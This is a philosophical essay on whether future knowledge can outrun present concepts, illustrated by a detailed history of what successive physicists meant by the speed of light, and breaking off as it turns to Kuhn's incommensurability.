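# Can future knowledge outrun the concepts people have now?

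## What would it mean for knowledge to outrun the concepts people have?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, where it comes from and how far it can reach. Much of it concerns people who can ask a question but cannot settle the answer. But a person may also be ignorant because they lack the concepts needed to ask the question. More evidence will not help someone who cannot form the thought it supports.

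*Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2017), a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, divides knowing into two steps. To know that mercury is toxic, someone must first be able to think or say that it is, and then have good reason to believe it. The second step usually gets all the attention because it is ordinarily the harder one. Sometimes, however, much of the difficulty is in the first. The essay's example is the expansion of the universe, where conceiving of the idea was an achievement in itself, separate from discovering that it was true.

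If knowledge can outrun the concepts people have, future knowledge might differ from present knowledge in more than quantity. People three centuries from now might know things that nobody alive today could even wonder about. People disagree about how often this happens and whether a lack of concepts can ever be a permanent barrier, and these questions are easy to confuse without a few distinctions.

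### Concepts and grasp

A concept is a mental or linguistic means of sorting or thinking about things, and certain thoughts cannot be stated without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". To believe that Dave is taller than Cathy, a person needs some way of thinking about Dave, Cathy and being taller. Someone with no way of thinking about being taller could not hold that belief, even if they could see Dave and Cathy standing side by side.

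Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Most cognitive scientists treat them as mental representations, something like words in the mind. Some philosophers, sceptical of such inner words, treat them as abilities. On this view, having the concept "cat" means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw conclusions about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract objects, meanings that exist whether or not anyone has them in mind. Christopher Peacocke, who takes this last view, objects that if concepts were mental representations, a concept nobody had acquired would be a representation in nobody's mind, which makes no sense. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that a kind of representation can exist before any mind contains an instance of it. Their reply seems good enough for present purposes. All three views can therefore make sense of a concept that nobody yet has,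 so the possibility of missing concepts does not depend on which view is right.

A person can have a true sentence without having the thought it states. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, imagines that Alice is thinking about exactly one fact. Anybody can then stipulate that the made-up sentence "Xyzzies" states that fact. Pruss uses this example to argue that a language can express any fact that a person can single out in this way. A bystander who accepts the stipulation knows that "Xyzzies" is true, because it states a fact, but doesn't know whether it concerns Alice's aunt or the boiling point of lead.

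Less contrived cases are common. A student who reads in a reliable textbook that electrons have spin one-half knows that the sentence is true, but may be unable to do anything with it except repeat it in an exam. The student lacks a grasp of the idea, which means understanding it well enough to use it, draw consequences from it and see why it holds. Grasp comes in degrees. An electrician and a physicist both grasp voltage, but the physicist can probably say more about why the rules work.

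The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Someone can know that it is raining just by looking, and know almost nothing about what rain is or why it falls. Such knowledge is easy to get and comes in isolated pieces, while understanding requires seeing how things are connected. A person who understands why a metal bar rusted sees how the damp air, the metal and the rust are connected. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Conspiracy theorists have plenty of it, and the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

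It is also unclear how much one person can help another understand something just by telling them about it. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett uses "optimists" for people who think testimony can transmit understanding as it transmits ordinary knowledge, and "pessimists" for people who deny this. If the pessimists are right, a reliable source could tell a listener any number of truths, and the listener would still have to come to understand them on their own.

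### Three grades of the claim

The claim that future knowledge will go beyond people today can mean three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

(a) *An unknown answer.* People can ask the question now but do not know the answer. Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, gives the example of not knowing how much change is in one's wallet. He also gives the example of whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even. Nobody will ever find out, because the evidence is gone, but the question needs no new concepts, since a child can understand it and both possible answers.

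(b) *A missing concept.* People cannot state the question now, but they could learn the concepts it needs. A four-year-old cannot ask whether her parents' mortgage has a fixed rate until she learns what mortgages and interest rates are. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, finds the same thing among adults and experts. He imagines a pre-modern physicist in the tradition of Aristotle. The physicist doesn't wonder how many legs a mayfly has, because he has read in Aristotle that it walks on four and thinks he knows. He also doesn't wonder what force keeps the planets in their orbits. In Aristotle's physics, heavenly bodies move in circles by nature, so no force is needed, and the physicist arguably lacks the concept of force that the question requires.

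He is unaware of his ignorance in both cases. He could learn about the mayfly by spending an afternoon by a pond, but even recognising his ignorance about the planets would be, in Wilholt's words, "a tremendous intellectual achievement". Wilholt calls this second condition "thoroughly opaque ignorance", in which a person's concepts and background beliefs leave them unable to ask the question or to recognise it as a real one.

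(c) *A permanent barrier.* No human could ever learn the concepts, however much time or teaching they had. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" when a mind, by its nature, cannot form the concepts for some truth. For example, a squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and schooling will not change that. Nobody can give an example of a fact that is beyond humans in the same way, because they would have to state the fact. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2016) accepts this and concludes that the case for such facts has to rest on general arguments, such as the analogy with simpler animals.

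An unknown answer is harder to distinguish from a missing concept than these examples suggest, because people can easily ask a question whose answer they cannot yet conceive. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wanted to know why Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts over time by more than the known planets could explain. He proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury. The right answer came from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which nobody had yet formulated. Wilholt says that Le Verrier had not thought of this answer and could not have.

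Wilholt takes his analysis of the case from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who described two kinds of predicament. In a "p-predicament", a person believes that a question has a right answer but can think of none that escapes decisive objections. Prison guards who find an escape tunnel but cannot imagine where the prisoner put the dirt are in this position. In a "b-predicament", the question has a right answer but the person cannot conceive of it. Le Verrier was in a b-predicament but not a p-predicament, because he had a candidate answer that looked good to him. He therefore had no reason to suspect that he lacked a concept he needed. People can thus lack a concept without noticing, and being able to ask a question is weak evidence that they can state its answer.

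This can also happen outside physics. In *Ignorance and Investigation*, Vogt and Haas consider the question of how human beings can live well. Anyone can ask it, but a person who thinks hard about it may have to refine its terms and acquire new concepts. How common this condition is remains unsettled. Hoyningen-Huene's *Strong Incommensurability and Deeply Opaque Ignorance* (2019) examines "deeply opaque ignorance" through the cases of Mercury's orbit, viruses and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease), and raises the possibility that scientists are normally in this state.

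Conversely, people can understand a question perfectly and be wrong to think that it has an answer. Wilholt's example, from the old medicine of bodily fluids, is the question of why yellow bile causes warm diseases while phlegm causes cold ones. The question is grammatical, but there is nothing to find out, so people who can't answer it aren't missing any knowledge.

None of the cases of missing concepts is evidence for a permanent barrier. Stephen Meskin, a reader commenting on the Oxford University Press essay, wrote that some facts "were ineffable in the past but are not now", and offered the classification of finite simple groups, a large theorem of modern algebra, as an example. That theorem was never ineffable in the sense the essay intends, because humans were able to develop the concepts they lacked. The same is true of every episode a historian can describe, since the historian has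 to understand the later idea to say that earlier people lacked it. History can therefore show that people have overcome many conceptual barriers, but not that they can overcome all of them, because a barrier nobody ever crossed would leave no such episode to describe.

Hofweber separates the two claims more cleanly by imagining a creature that can think the thought in question, has mastered a human language and wants to explain the thought. The barrier is permanent only if the creature would fail however hard it tried. The Aristotelian physicist does not seem to face such a barrier, since he could presumably learn what a force is from a patient tutor from a later century, as schoolchildren do. The fact that people will never learn a concept is not enough to make the barrier permanent either. Peacocke points out that the expanding Sun might wipe out humanity before anyone gets far enough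 to acquire some concepts, in which case people would miss them because of bad timing rather than any defect in human minds.

### Inscrutable to whom, and when?

An idea is inscrutable to a person who cannot state or follow it with the concepts they have, so whether it is inscrutable depends on the person and the date. A fixed-rate mortgage is inscrutable to a four-year-old and routine to a banker, and it may be routine to the child by the time she is thirty. Whole scientific communities can be in the child's position. According to *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn came to hold that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory had arrived. He connected this with incommensurability, in which the central terms of two theories cannot be translated into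 each other. Calling an idea inscrutable to every human at every time asserts a permanent barrier, which needs a separate argument.

An idea can be hard to get at without being inscrutable. Difficulty is the most common reason. A player may spend a week failing to solve a chess problem, but knows all along what would count as solving it. Another reason is secrecy. Only the writer knows what is in a sealed letter, but other people can usually find out by opening it.

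Facts that are too long for anyone to think through are a subtler case. Hofweber's example is the distance from every grain of sand on Earth to every other. With about 10²⁴ grains there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, so no one will live long enough to think the whole fact through. But each part is trivial, such as the fact that one grain lies two millimetres from another, and a mind like ours could think through all of them with more time and memory. Hofweber sets such facts aside as too big, whereas an ineffable fact would be too alien. He admits that it is not completely clear how to make this distinction precise. A theory whose parts made sense only when someone held all of them in mind at once would be hard to classify as either.

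Unlike "xyzzies", which has a meaning because somebody stipulated one, a nonsense string of syllables has no meaning for a tutor to explain. A person who cannot follow an idea may be unable to tell, from the idea alone, whether it is beyond them or empty. W. V. Quine's "inscrutability of reference" is, despite its name, a separate thesis, that the evidence of what speakers say and do never determines exactly which things their words pick out.

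Knowledge might also outrun present concepts in some areas but not others. One commenter on *Ontological cluelessness*, a 2025 forum post about how inadequate humanity's current categories might be, doubts that anybody will need to revise "five" or "sodium chloride" to understand addition or salt. But the commenter expects at least one extreme change in what people think the cosmos is made of, because relativity and quantum mechanics give incompatible accounts of it.

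Two questions remain. The first is whether later knowledge can exceed the concepts people have now and, if so, whether the barrier is temporary or permanent. The second is how anyone can judge that they have fully grasped an idea, since people can know a sentence is true without understanding it, and can feel that they understand when they do not. The speed of light is a good starting point for the first question because people used much the same phrase for centuries while the ideas behind it changed.

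## What did each generation mean by the speed of light?

The history begins with people who did not think light had a speed. Many ancient writers explained sight by rays that leave the eye. A person who opens their eyes at night sees the stars at once, so such rays would have to reach the stars instantly. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle argued instead that light was a condition that the presence of fire produces in transparent substances such as air or water. Darkness was the absence of that condition. On this view, light is not a body and does not travel.

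Empedocles, an earlier philosopher, described light as "travelling" too quickly for anyone to notice. Aristotle replied that people might miss such a movement over a short distance, but could hardly miss it from the far east to the far west.

*From aether theory to Special Relativity* (2013) counts Aristotle among those who thought the speed of light infinite. This is convenient shorthand, but he thought light doesn't travel at all, so it has no speed. Similarly, when a woman has her first child, her own mother becomes a grandmother at that moment, even if she lives on another continent, without anything travelling to her. Aristotle still had the concept of travelling light, since he stated the idea and argued, wrongly, against it.

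Ibn al-Haytham, a mathematician who worked in Cairo around the year 1000 and was known in Europe as Alhazen, rejected the idea that the eye sends out rays. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ibn Al-Haytham, Abū* (2008), he thought such rays "futile and superfluous". If they were material, they would have to fill the visible heavens almost as soon as a person opened their eyes, which he found absurd. If they were not material, they could not feel anything, and could at most carry something back from the object to the eye. But light already travels from the object to the eye through the air, so the rays would be unnecessary.

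Alhazen also explained refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water, by treating light as a movement that is slower in denser bodies. His explanation gave light a speed but didn't put a number on it. His readers could ask whether light moves faster in air than in water, but nobody managed to check until 1850.

### A wager about a torch

In his *Correspondence*, Descartes describes a 1634 quarrel about light with the Dutch scholar Isaac Beeckman, in which each staked his whole philosophy on the result of an experiment. Beeckman held that light takes time to move. He proposed that a man wave a torch at night while watching its reflection in a mirror a quarter of a mile away. If Beeckman was right, the man would feel his hand move before he saw the reflection move.

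The next day Descartes offered what he thought was a better test, using eclipses of the Moon. He supposed that the torchlight took one twenty-fourth of a pulse beat to reach the mirror and return, a delay too short for Beeckman's observer to notice. Light would then cover half a mile in that time, or twelve miles per pulse beat. Descartes put the Moon at fifty times the Earth's radius, and the radius at 600 miles, so the trip to the Moon and back would be 60,000 miles and would take light 5,000 pulse beats, or about an hour. People would therefore see an eclipse an hour late, when the Sun had moved on and was no longer in line with the Earth and the Moon, but astronomers had always found the three in line.

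This is a good argument against light that slow, but a poor one for light that takes no time. On modern figures the round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, and no astronomer of the period would have noticed so small a discrepancy in an eclipse. The delay in the torch experiment would have been even smaller, about three millionths of a second, so Descartes would have won the bet even though light does take time to travel.

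Descartes also insisted that light "arrives" at the eye instantly, and complained when Beeckman reported him as claiming that it "moves" there instantly. According to a text from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2010), Descartes thought that an incompressible material medium fills all of space, and that light is motion passed directly through it. Similarly, if someone pushes one end of a perfectly rigid rod, the other end moves at the same moment, though nothing has travelled along the rod. For Descartes, fully understanding light would have meant knowing how the particles of the medium push on one another. He and Beeckman disagreed about what light was, but they agreed on what a delay would look like, so they were disputing the unknown answer to a question they both understood.

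### From a delay to a speed

In 1676, the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer found a delay in the eclipses of Jupiter's moons while working at the Paris Observatory. Astronomers there were timing these eclipses because observers in different places could use them as a shared clock to work out their longitudes. *A Demonstration Concerning the Motion of Light*, the 1677 English version of his paper, opens with the question of whether light reaches distant places in an instant or "requireth time".

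Io, the innermost of the four moons then known, goes round Jupiter in about 42½ hours and passes through the planet's shadow each time. When the Earth is moving away from Jupiter, the light from each reappearance has further to go than the light from the one before, so the reappearances should seem to come slightly late. When the Earth is approaching, the eclipses should seem to come early. Over a single revolution of Io, the Earth's distance from Jupiter changes by at least 210 Earth diameters. If light took one second to cross each diameter, one revolution would look 3½ minutes too long and another, half a year or so later, 3½ minutes too short. Nobody saw a difference that large, but Rømer found that the small differences became considerable over forty revolutions. He concluded that light needs 22 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. In September he told the Academy of Sciences to expect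 a late reappearance of Io, and on 9 November it came ten minutes later than the August observations had suggested.

The paper contains no figure for the speed of light. To get one, divide the distance by the time. The modern value for the diameter of the Earth's orbit is about 299.2 million kilometres, and 22 minutes is 1,320 seconds:

299,200,000 km ÷ 1,320 s ≈ 227,000 km/s

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens was the first to calculate the speed of light by dividing a distance by a time. He put it at more than 600,000 times the speed of sound, and added that this was still nothing like instantaneous. Bobis and Lequeux (2008), in *Cassini, Rømer and the Velocity of Light*, convert his result to 230,000 km/s. This is about 24 per cent too low, because light crosses the Earth's orbit in a little over sixteen and a half minutes, less time than he assumed. They suggest that Rømer never tried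 the calculation because he considered the speed "inconceivably large". But he can't have lacked the concept in any deep sense, since he had both the distance and the time and could have divided one by the other.

Giovanni Domenico Cassini, the head of the observatory, thought of the explanation before Rømer published it. In August 1676 he announced that light seemed to take ten or eleven minutes to cross half the Earth's orbit, but he later changed his mind. Bobis and Lequeux trace his doubts mainly to Jupiter's other three moons, which should have shown the same delay as Io but did not clearly do so. He thought an off-centre orbit or some unknown cause might explain Io's delay instead. Rømer replied, in a letter to Huygens, that the other moons' eclipses are harder to time because those moons pass into shadow less often and move more slowly. He added that they have unexplained irregularities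 two or three times as large as the delay. This was an ordinary scientific disagreement, with respectable arguments on both sides. Cassini understood the hypothesis well and could say what evidence would have persuaded him.

Many French astronomers rejected the finite speed of light until 1728, when the English astronomer James Bradley discovered aberration, a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. Just as someone walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, an astronomer on the moving Earth has to tilt a telescope forward so that starlight runs down the middle of the tube. The Earth moves at about 30 km/s and light about ten thousand times faster, so the tilt is about one ten-thousandth of a radian, or 20 seconds of arc, and its direction changes as the Earth goes round the Sun. If light arrived instantly, there would be no tilt.

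Bobis and Lequeux also report that Cassini and his colleague Jean Picard had seen the Pole Star shift in 1671 without knowing why. Cassini considered a wobble of the Earth's axis, faults in the instruments and smoke from the city as possible causes. Like Le Verrier with Mercury, he could ask the question without having thought of the answer. But the right answer needed only a moving Earth and light that takes time to travel, and astronomers were familiar with both ideas but had not put them together. A person can fail to think of an explanation despite already having every concept it requires.

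By this time the speed was a property of light. Ellis and Uzan's *'c' is the speed of light, isn't it?* compares its status to that of the speed of sound, as people did at the time. In 1707 Bernard de Fontenelle, the secretary of the Academy, asked why light should be able to cross space in an instant when a piece of marble could not.

### The speed of a wave in a medium

In 1849 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light on the ground. He sent light out through the gaps of a spinning toothed wheel in Suresnes, outside Paris, to a mirror on Montmartre 8.6 kilometres away. The round trip takes about 58 millionths of a second. If the wheel turns fast enough, a tooth has replaced the gap by the time the light gets back, and the observer sees nothing. The wheel's rate of rotation then gives the travel time.

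A year later Léon Foucault used a rotating mirror to compare light in air and in water, and found it slower in water. Alhazen had said the same, but by 1850 the comparison mattered because it could test two theories of light. If light was made of particles, as Newton had thought, it should speed up on entering water, whereas waves should slow down. Ellis and Uzan say that the success of the wave theory led almost all physicists to believe in the ether, an invisible medium that carries light as air carries sound.

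The speed of light then became a property of the ether. A physicist can calculate the speed of sound from the temperature and pressure of a gas, so fully understanding the speed of light would presumably have meant calculating it from the mechanical properties of the ether. Physicists could also now ask how fast the Earth moves through the ether and whether moving water carries the ether along with it. These questions would have meant little to Rømer, whose argument did not need a medium.

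Augustin-Jean Fresnel, one of the founders of the wave theory, had already given an answer to the second question. François Arago had looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the way glass bends starlight and had found none, and Fresnel wanted to explain why. He worked with the refractive index n, the number of times slower light travels in a material than in empty space. For water n is about 4/3. If c is the speed of light in empty space, light moves through still water at c/n. Fresnel proposed that in water flowing at speed v, in the same direction as the light, its speed is:

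c/n + v(1 − 1/n²)

The term in brackets came from Fresnel's picture of the ether. He supposed that the ether inside a material is n² times as dense as the ether outside, and that the moving material carries only the extra ether with it. The extra ether is a fraction (n² − 1)/n² of the total, or 1 − 1/n². For water this is 7/16, or about 0.44. If water flows at 7 metres per second, the light gains about 3 metres per second on Fresnel's formula, compared with 7 if the water carried all its ether along and nothing if it carried none.

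In 1851 Fizeau detected a change of three metres per second in the speed of light through water, which is about 225,000 kilometres per second. He split a beam of light in two and sent one half with a current of water and the other half against it. When he brought the halves back together, they made a pattern of bright and dark bands, which shifted when the water flowed. *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) reports that the shift agreed with Fresnel's partial drag, within experimental error, and ruled out both full drag and no drag. The ordinary rule for adding speeds, by which a passenger who walks forward on a train moves at the train's speed plus walking speed, would have given c/n + v. According to *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025), light in moving water does not fully obey that rule.

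Physicists had good reason to dislike the idea that moving water partly drags the ether along. The refractive index differs slightly for each colour, so the same water would have to drag one amount of ether for red light and another for blue. *From Drag to Invariance* describes leading physicists who rejected partial drag but still had to use Fresnel's coefficient because it fitted the data.

### A number from electricity

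In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured a combination of electric and magnetic constants, using only electrical and magnetic apparatus. The result had the units of a speed and agreed with the speed of light. In modern notation the constants are ε₀ = 8.854 × 10⁻¹² and μ₀ = 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ in SI units, and 1/√(ε₀μ₀) is 2.998 × 10⁸ metres per second. According to Ellis and Uzan, this agreement was a coincidence until 1865, when James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in the electromagnetic field.

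The speed now described much more than light. *Universal Constants, Standard Models and Fundamental Metrology* (2009) places the decisive step after Maxwell, with Heinrich Hertz, who produced electromagnetic waves and found that their speed was compatible with the known speed of light. Either way, by 1890 people could calculate the speed of light from measurements on magnets, though in 1840 they could not have said how the two were related.

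Maxwell's equations contain a single speed but don't specify who is measuring it. Under the ordinary rule for adding speeds, someone chasing a beam of light should find it slower than someone standing still does. *From aether theory to Special Relativity* notes that only an infinite speed would be the same for everyone under that rule. Descartes thought light had infinite speed, so his view would not have raised this problem. Maxwell's speed was finite, so physicists took the equations to hold exactly only for an observer at rest in the ether, which implied that careful measurements should reveal the Earth's motion through it.

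Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for that motion in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, recombined them and slowly turned the apparatus. The Earth's motion should have changed the travel times by different amounts in the two arms. The expected effect depended on the square of the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light, which is about one part in a hundred million. Their apparatus could detect an effect that small, but they did not find the shift they expected.

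This did not force anyone to give up the ether. *Fizeau's "aether-drag" experiment in the undergraduate laboratory* (2012) recounts how George FitzGerald proposed that objects shorten in the direction they move, which would hide the effect. In 1895 Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's formula from a theory of electricity and matter in which the ether stays still, even inside moving water. In his theory, the moving water affects the light because the water's charged particles respond to it. So Fresnel's formula already had two explanations that contradicted each other, both using the ether.

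### Which events happen at the same time?

Albert Einstein began his 1905 paper on relativity with two principles. The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move steadily, and light in empty space always has the same speed, whatever the motion of its source. Together they imply that someone chasing a beam of light and someone standing still will measure the same speed for it. This contradicts the ordinary rule for adding speeds. Einstein resolved the contradiction by questioning an assumption behind the rule, that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time.

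A lamp flashes once in the middle of a moving railway carriage. For a passenger, the light travels the same distance at the same speed to each end, so it reaches both ends at the same time. For someone on the platform, the carriage moves forward while the light is travelling, so the rear wall moves toward the light and the front wall moves away from it. Both beams have the same speed for this observer too, so the light reaches the rear wall first.

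Under the old rule, the observer on the platform would have added the train's speed to the forward beam and subtracted it from the backward one, and the two observers would have agreed. They disagree only because light has the same speed for both. Einstein concluded that neither is mistaken, and that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. This is called the relativity of simultaneity. For a train 300 metres long moving at 30 metres per second, the two observers differ by about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, so it's not surprising that nobody had noticed.

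Einstein also had to say what it means for two distant clocks to agree. Suppose a light signal leaves one clock at noon, bounces off the other and returns ten seconds later. The clocks agree if the distant one read five seconds past noon when the signal reached it. A passenger and someone on the platform can both follow this procedure correctly and still set their clocks differently.

Einstein's relativity of simultaneity is a much better example of a missing concept than anything in the dispute between Rømer and Cassini. If someone had told Rømer that two events may be simultaneous for one person and not for another, he would probably have agreed at once and misunderstood. He knew that people at different distances *see* an event at different times, and his method corrected for this to recover when the event really happened. Einstein showed that observers can still disagree after making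 all these corrections properly. Rømer took for granted that there was a single true time at Jupiter and in Paris, and it is hard to see how he could have formulated a doubt about that. He would have had as much trouble with a finite speed that is the same for everyone. He had the words for it, but it would have looked to him like a contradiction.

One of the main questions of nineteenth-century physics, how fast the Earth moves through the ether, also lost its point. If no observer can claim to be the one truly at rest, there may be no such speed to find. Physicists had understood the question well and built superb instruments to answer it, but it turned out to be more like Wilholt's question about yellow bile.

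### The same formula without the ether

In 1907 Max Laue derived Fresnel's formula from Einstein's theory. He needed only Einstein's rule for adding speeds. If something moves at speed u relative to the water, and the water moves at speed v relative to the laboratory, its speed in the laboratory is not u + v but:

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

Light moves through the water at u = c/n. Putting that in gives:

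w = (c/n + v) / (1 + v/(nc))

To see how much the light gains from the flow, subtract c/n from both sides. The terms in c/n cancel, leaving v − v/n² on top:

w − c/n = v(1 − 1/n²) / (1 + v/(nc))

For water flowing at 7 metres per second, v/(nc) is about two parts in a hundred million, so the denominator is practically 1 and the formula reduces to Fresnel's. In empty space, where n = 1, the light gains no speed and moves at c. Fresnel would have said this is because empty space contains no extra ether to carry. In Einstein's theory, it is the principle that everyone measures the same speed.

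In Einstein's theory, the relativity of simultaneity took the place of the dragged ether. *Rethinking the Foundations of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2011) goes through the derivation line by line. The term uv/c² enters because the two observers assign different times to events in different places. Moving clocks also run slow and moving rods are shorter, but those effects depend on the square of v/c and are far too small to matter in Fizeau's tube. The missing part of the drag, −v/n², therefore comes entirely from the relativity of simultaneity. According to Einstein's theory, Fizeau measured a consequence of it in 1851, about fifty years before anyone had the concept.

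Einstein did not at first see Fizeau's result as an example of his own rule for adding speeds. *Albert Einstein and the Fizeau 1851 Water Tube Experiment* (2012) quotes the historian John Norton, who writes that it "might seem surprising" that Einstein could publish the rule in 1905 without recognising such a vivid case of it. In later papers Einstein followed Laue's derivation. Yet late in life he told an interviewer that aberration and Fizeau's measurement were the experimental results that had influenced him most, and that "they were enough", according to *Fresnel's Mechanical Legacy Recovered* (2025). So even Einstein, who introduced the new idea and already had this experiment in mind, grasped the idea only partly at first and took some time to draw one of its simplest consequences.

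Some physicists resist the idea that the drag is purely a matter of space and time. *Fresnel's Mechanical Legacy Recovered* argues that Laue's derivation is mathematically equivalent to Lorentz's, so physicists had two explanations for the same coefficient and kept only one. On this reading, they dropped the question of mechanism without answering it. In *The physical origin of the Fresnel drag of light*, Drezet derives the formula from how light interacts with a moving material and argues that most of the effect does not depend on relativity.

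They have a point about mechanism. Water slows light because of what its atoms do, and nobody can derive its refractive index, n, from the geometry of space and time. But a calculation from atoms has to be repeated for each material, while Laue's argument explains why the same formula for the drag coefficient must hold for all of them. The two explanations can both be right. Geometry replaced the dragged ether, but it did not replace the atoms as the physical cause of light's slowing in water.

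### A constant that is not really about light

After 1905 physicists gradually stopped thinking of c as a fact about light. *Trialogue on the number of fundamental constants* describes it as the maximum speed of any object in nature, and says it would be just as fundamental in a world without photons, the particles of light. *Variation of the speed of light due to non-minimal coupling* supports this view by pointing out that relativity governs all the forces of nature, at least locally, which would be hard to understand if c were essentially a property of electromagnetic radiation.

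Ellis and Uzan give the different roles of c different symbols. One role is the speed of electromagnetic waves. Another is the constant that links measurements of space to measurements of time, which is also the limiting speed. As far as anyone can tell, the two are equal. But they would differ if the photon had a very small mass, because light would then travel slightly below the limit. In that case, the c in E = mc² would be the limiting speed rather than the speed of light.

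The most recent change came in 1983, when the international authorities on measurement fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. They did this because, by then, the main obstacle to measuring c more accurately was that laboratories could not reproduce the metre precisely enough. Timing a flash of light along a metal bar now measures the bar's length rather than the speed of light.

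In 1970 physicists didn't know whether the last digit of the speed of light, in metres per second, was an 8 or a 9. Nobody can discover the answer now, because a committee has since fixed the value by definition. Physicists can still ask questions about nature, such as whether light of every colour has the same speed or whether the photon has a mass. But the value is 299,792,458 mostly because people once based the metre on the size of the Earth and the second on its rotation. Someone who wanted to understand c fully in 1850 would have looked for the properties of the ether that produce this number, while a physicist today would want to know why there is a limiting speed at all.

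### What accumulated, and what physicists replaced

Measurements of the speed of light became more accurate over three centuries, although not steadily. *Foucault's method in new settings* (2014) gives figures for Bradley and for Jean-Baptiste Delambre, who repeated the work on Jupiter's moons more accurately. According to Physics Today, Edmond Halley cut Rømer's 22 minutes to 17. The last column of the table follows the periods in Ellis and Uzan.

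| Date | Method | Speed in km/s | What the speed belonged to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690 | Huygens, eclipses of Io | 230,000 | Light |
| 1694 | Halley, the same eclipses | about 300,000 | Light |
| 1728 | Bradley, aberration | 296,000 | Light |
| 1809 | Delambre, Jupiter's moons | 304,000 | Light |
| 1862 | Foucault, rotating mirror | 298,000 | The ether |
| 1983 | Definition of the metre | 299,792.458 exactly | Space and time |

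Physicists could keep Bradley's figure when they adopted the ether, and Foucault's when they abandoned it. Fresnel's formula lasted in the same way. But they replaced their account of what has this speed, what the speed is relative to, and how it combines with other speeds. The third column shows the figures settling, with some fluctuation, around a single value, while the fourth shows repeated changes in what people meant by the speed of light.

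An obvious objection to the second impression is that Rømer and Einstein were plainly talking about the same quantity. Both wanted to know how long light takes to get from one place to another. The calculation of 227,000 km/s combines Rømer's delay with a modern distance without translating either. The result is 24 per cent too low, which makes sense only if it is a value for the same quantity that modern physicists measure.

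The objection seems right about light. Rømer, Bradley and Foucault were all measuring how fast light travels, whatever they thought about ether or particles. The objection is less clearly right about c. If Ellis and Uzan are correct to separate the speed of light from the limiting speed, Rømer measured the first, and much of Einstein's theory is about the second. Rømer could not have meant the limiting speed, because he had no idea that there was one. Whether his words could still have referred to it depends on how words get their reference, a question for a later section.

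But even if Rømer and Einstein were talking about the same quantity, Rømer may not have been able to think everything Einstein thought about it. A child and a doctor can both talk about the child's fever, and the doctor can have thoughts about it that the child can't. If a modern physicist could visit Rømer in Paris, she could probably correct his 22 minutes in an afternoon, with a better clock and better tables for Io. Explaining why there is no single true time at Jupiter would take longer, and she would have to start with familiar examples of motion, such as boats, but nothing suggests he couldn't have learned it.

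## What makes two theories incommensurable?

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry and means having no common measure. Euclid applied it to lengths such as the side and the diagonal of a square. Suppose a rod fits exactly m times along the side and n times along the diagonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, n² = 2m². If m and n are both even, a rod twice as long also fits both lengths, so we can keep doubling the rod until at least one of the numbers is odd. Since n² is even, n is also even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k² and m is even too. This contradicts the fact that at least one of them is odd, so no rod, however short, fits both lengths exactly.

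People can still compare the lengths of a square's side and diagonal. The diagonal is longer, and a carpenter who cuts a 1.414-metre brace for a one-metre square will be out by less than a millimetre. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories in separate works of 1962. Both then had to explain repeatedly that people can compare incommensurable theories too.

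Kuhn got the idea in the 1940s, when he was a graduate student in physics reading Aristotle. Some passages looked like nonsense to him, and he could not believe that such an able thinker had written them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on incommensurability, the text suddenly made sense once he reinterpreted some of its central words. He had understood "motion" as a change of place. Aristotle's word, *kinesis*, also covers growth, changes of quality, and coming into being or passing away, so it applies to a falling stone, a ripening apple and a growing child.

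Aristotle's claim that a stone falls in order to reach its natural place sounds absurd if falling is only a change of position, but less so if falling is the same kind of change as a seedling's growth into a tree, which also heads toward an end and stops there. Kuhn gave up theoretical physics to work out what had happened when he came to read Aristotle this way.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a revolution always talk slightly at cross-purposes. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, finds in the book three ways the two sides differ: the standards by which they judge theories, the meanings of their words, and what they see when they look at the same thing. For example, an Aristotelian saw a weight on a string struggling to fall, while a Newtonian saw a pendulum. Kuhn wrote that the two sides "practice their trades in different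 worlds", and admitted that he could not explain in what sense.

Kuhn was attacking the idea that science grows by adding new facts to old ones. In an early draft he wrote that the result of a revolution is "not just the old one plus, but a new building". The history of the speed of light gives some support to both views. The claim about different worlds is hard to assess because Kuhn was unsure what it meant. Over the next thirty years he concentrated on the claim about concepts, which is much easier to test.

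### Kinds that cannot share members

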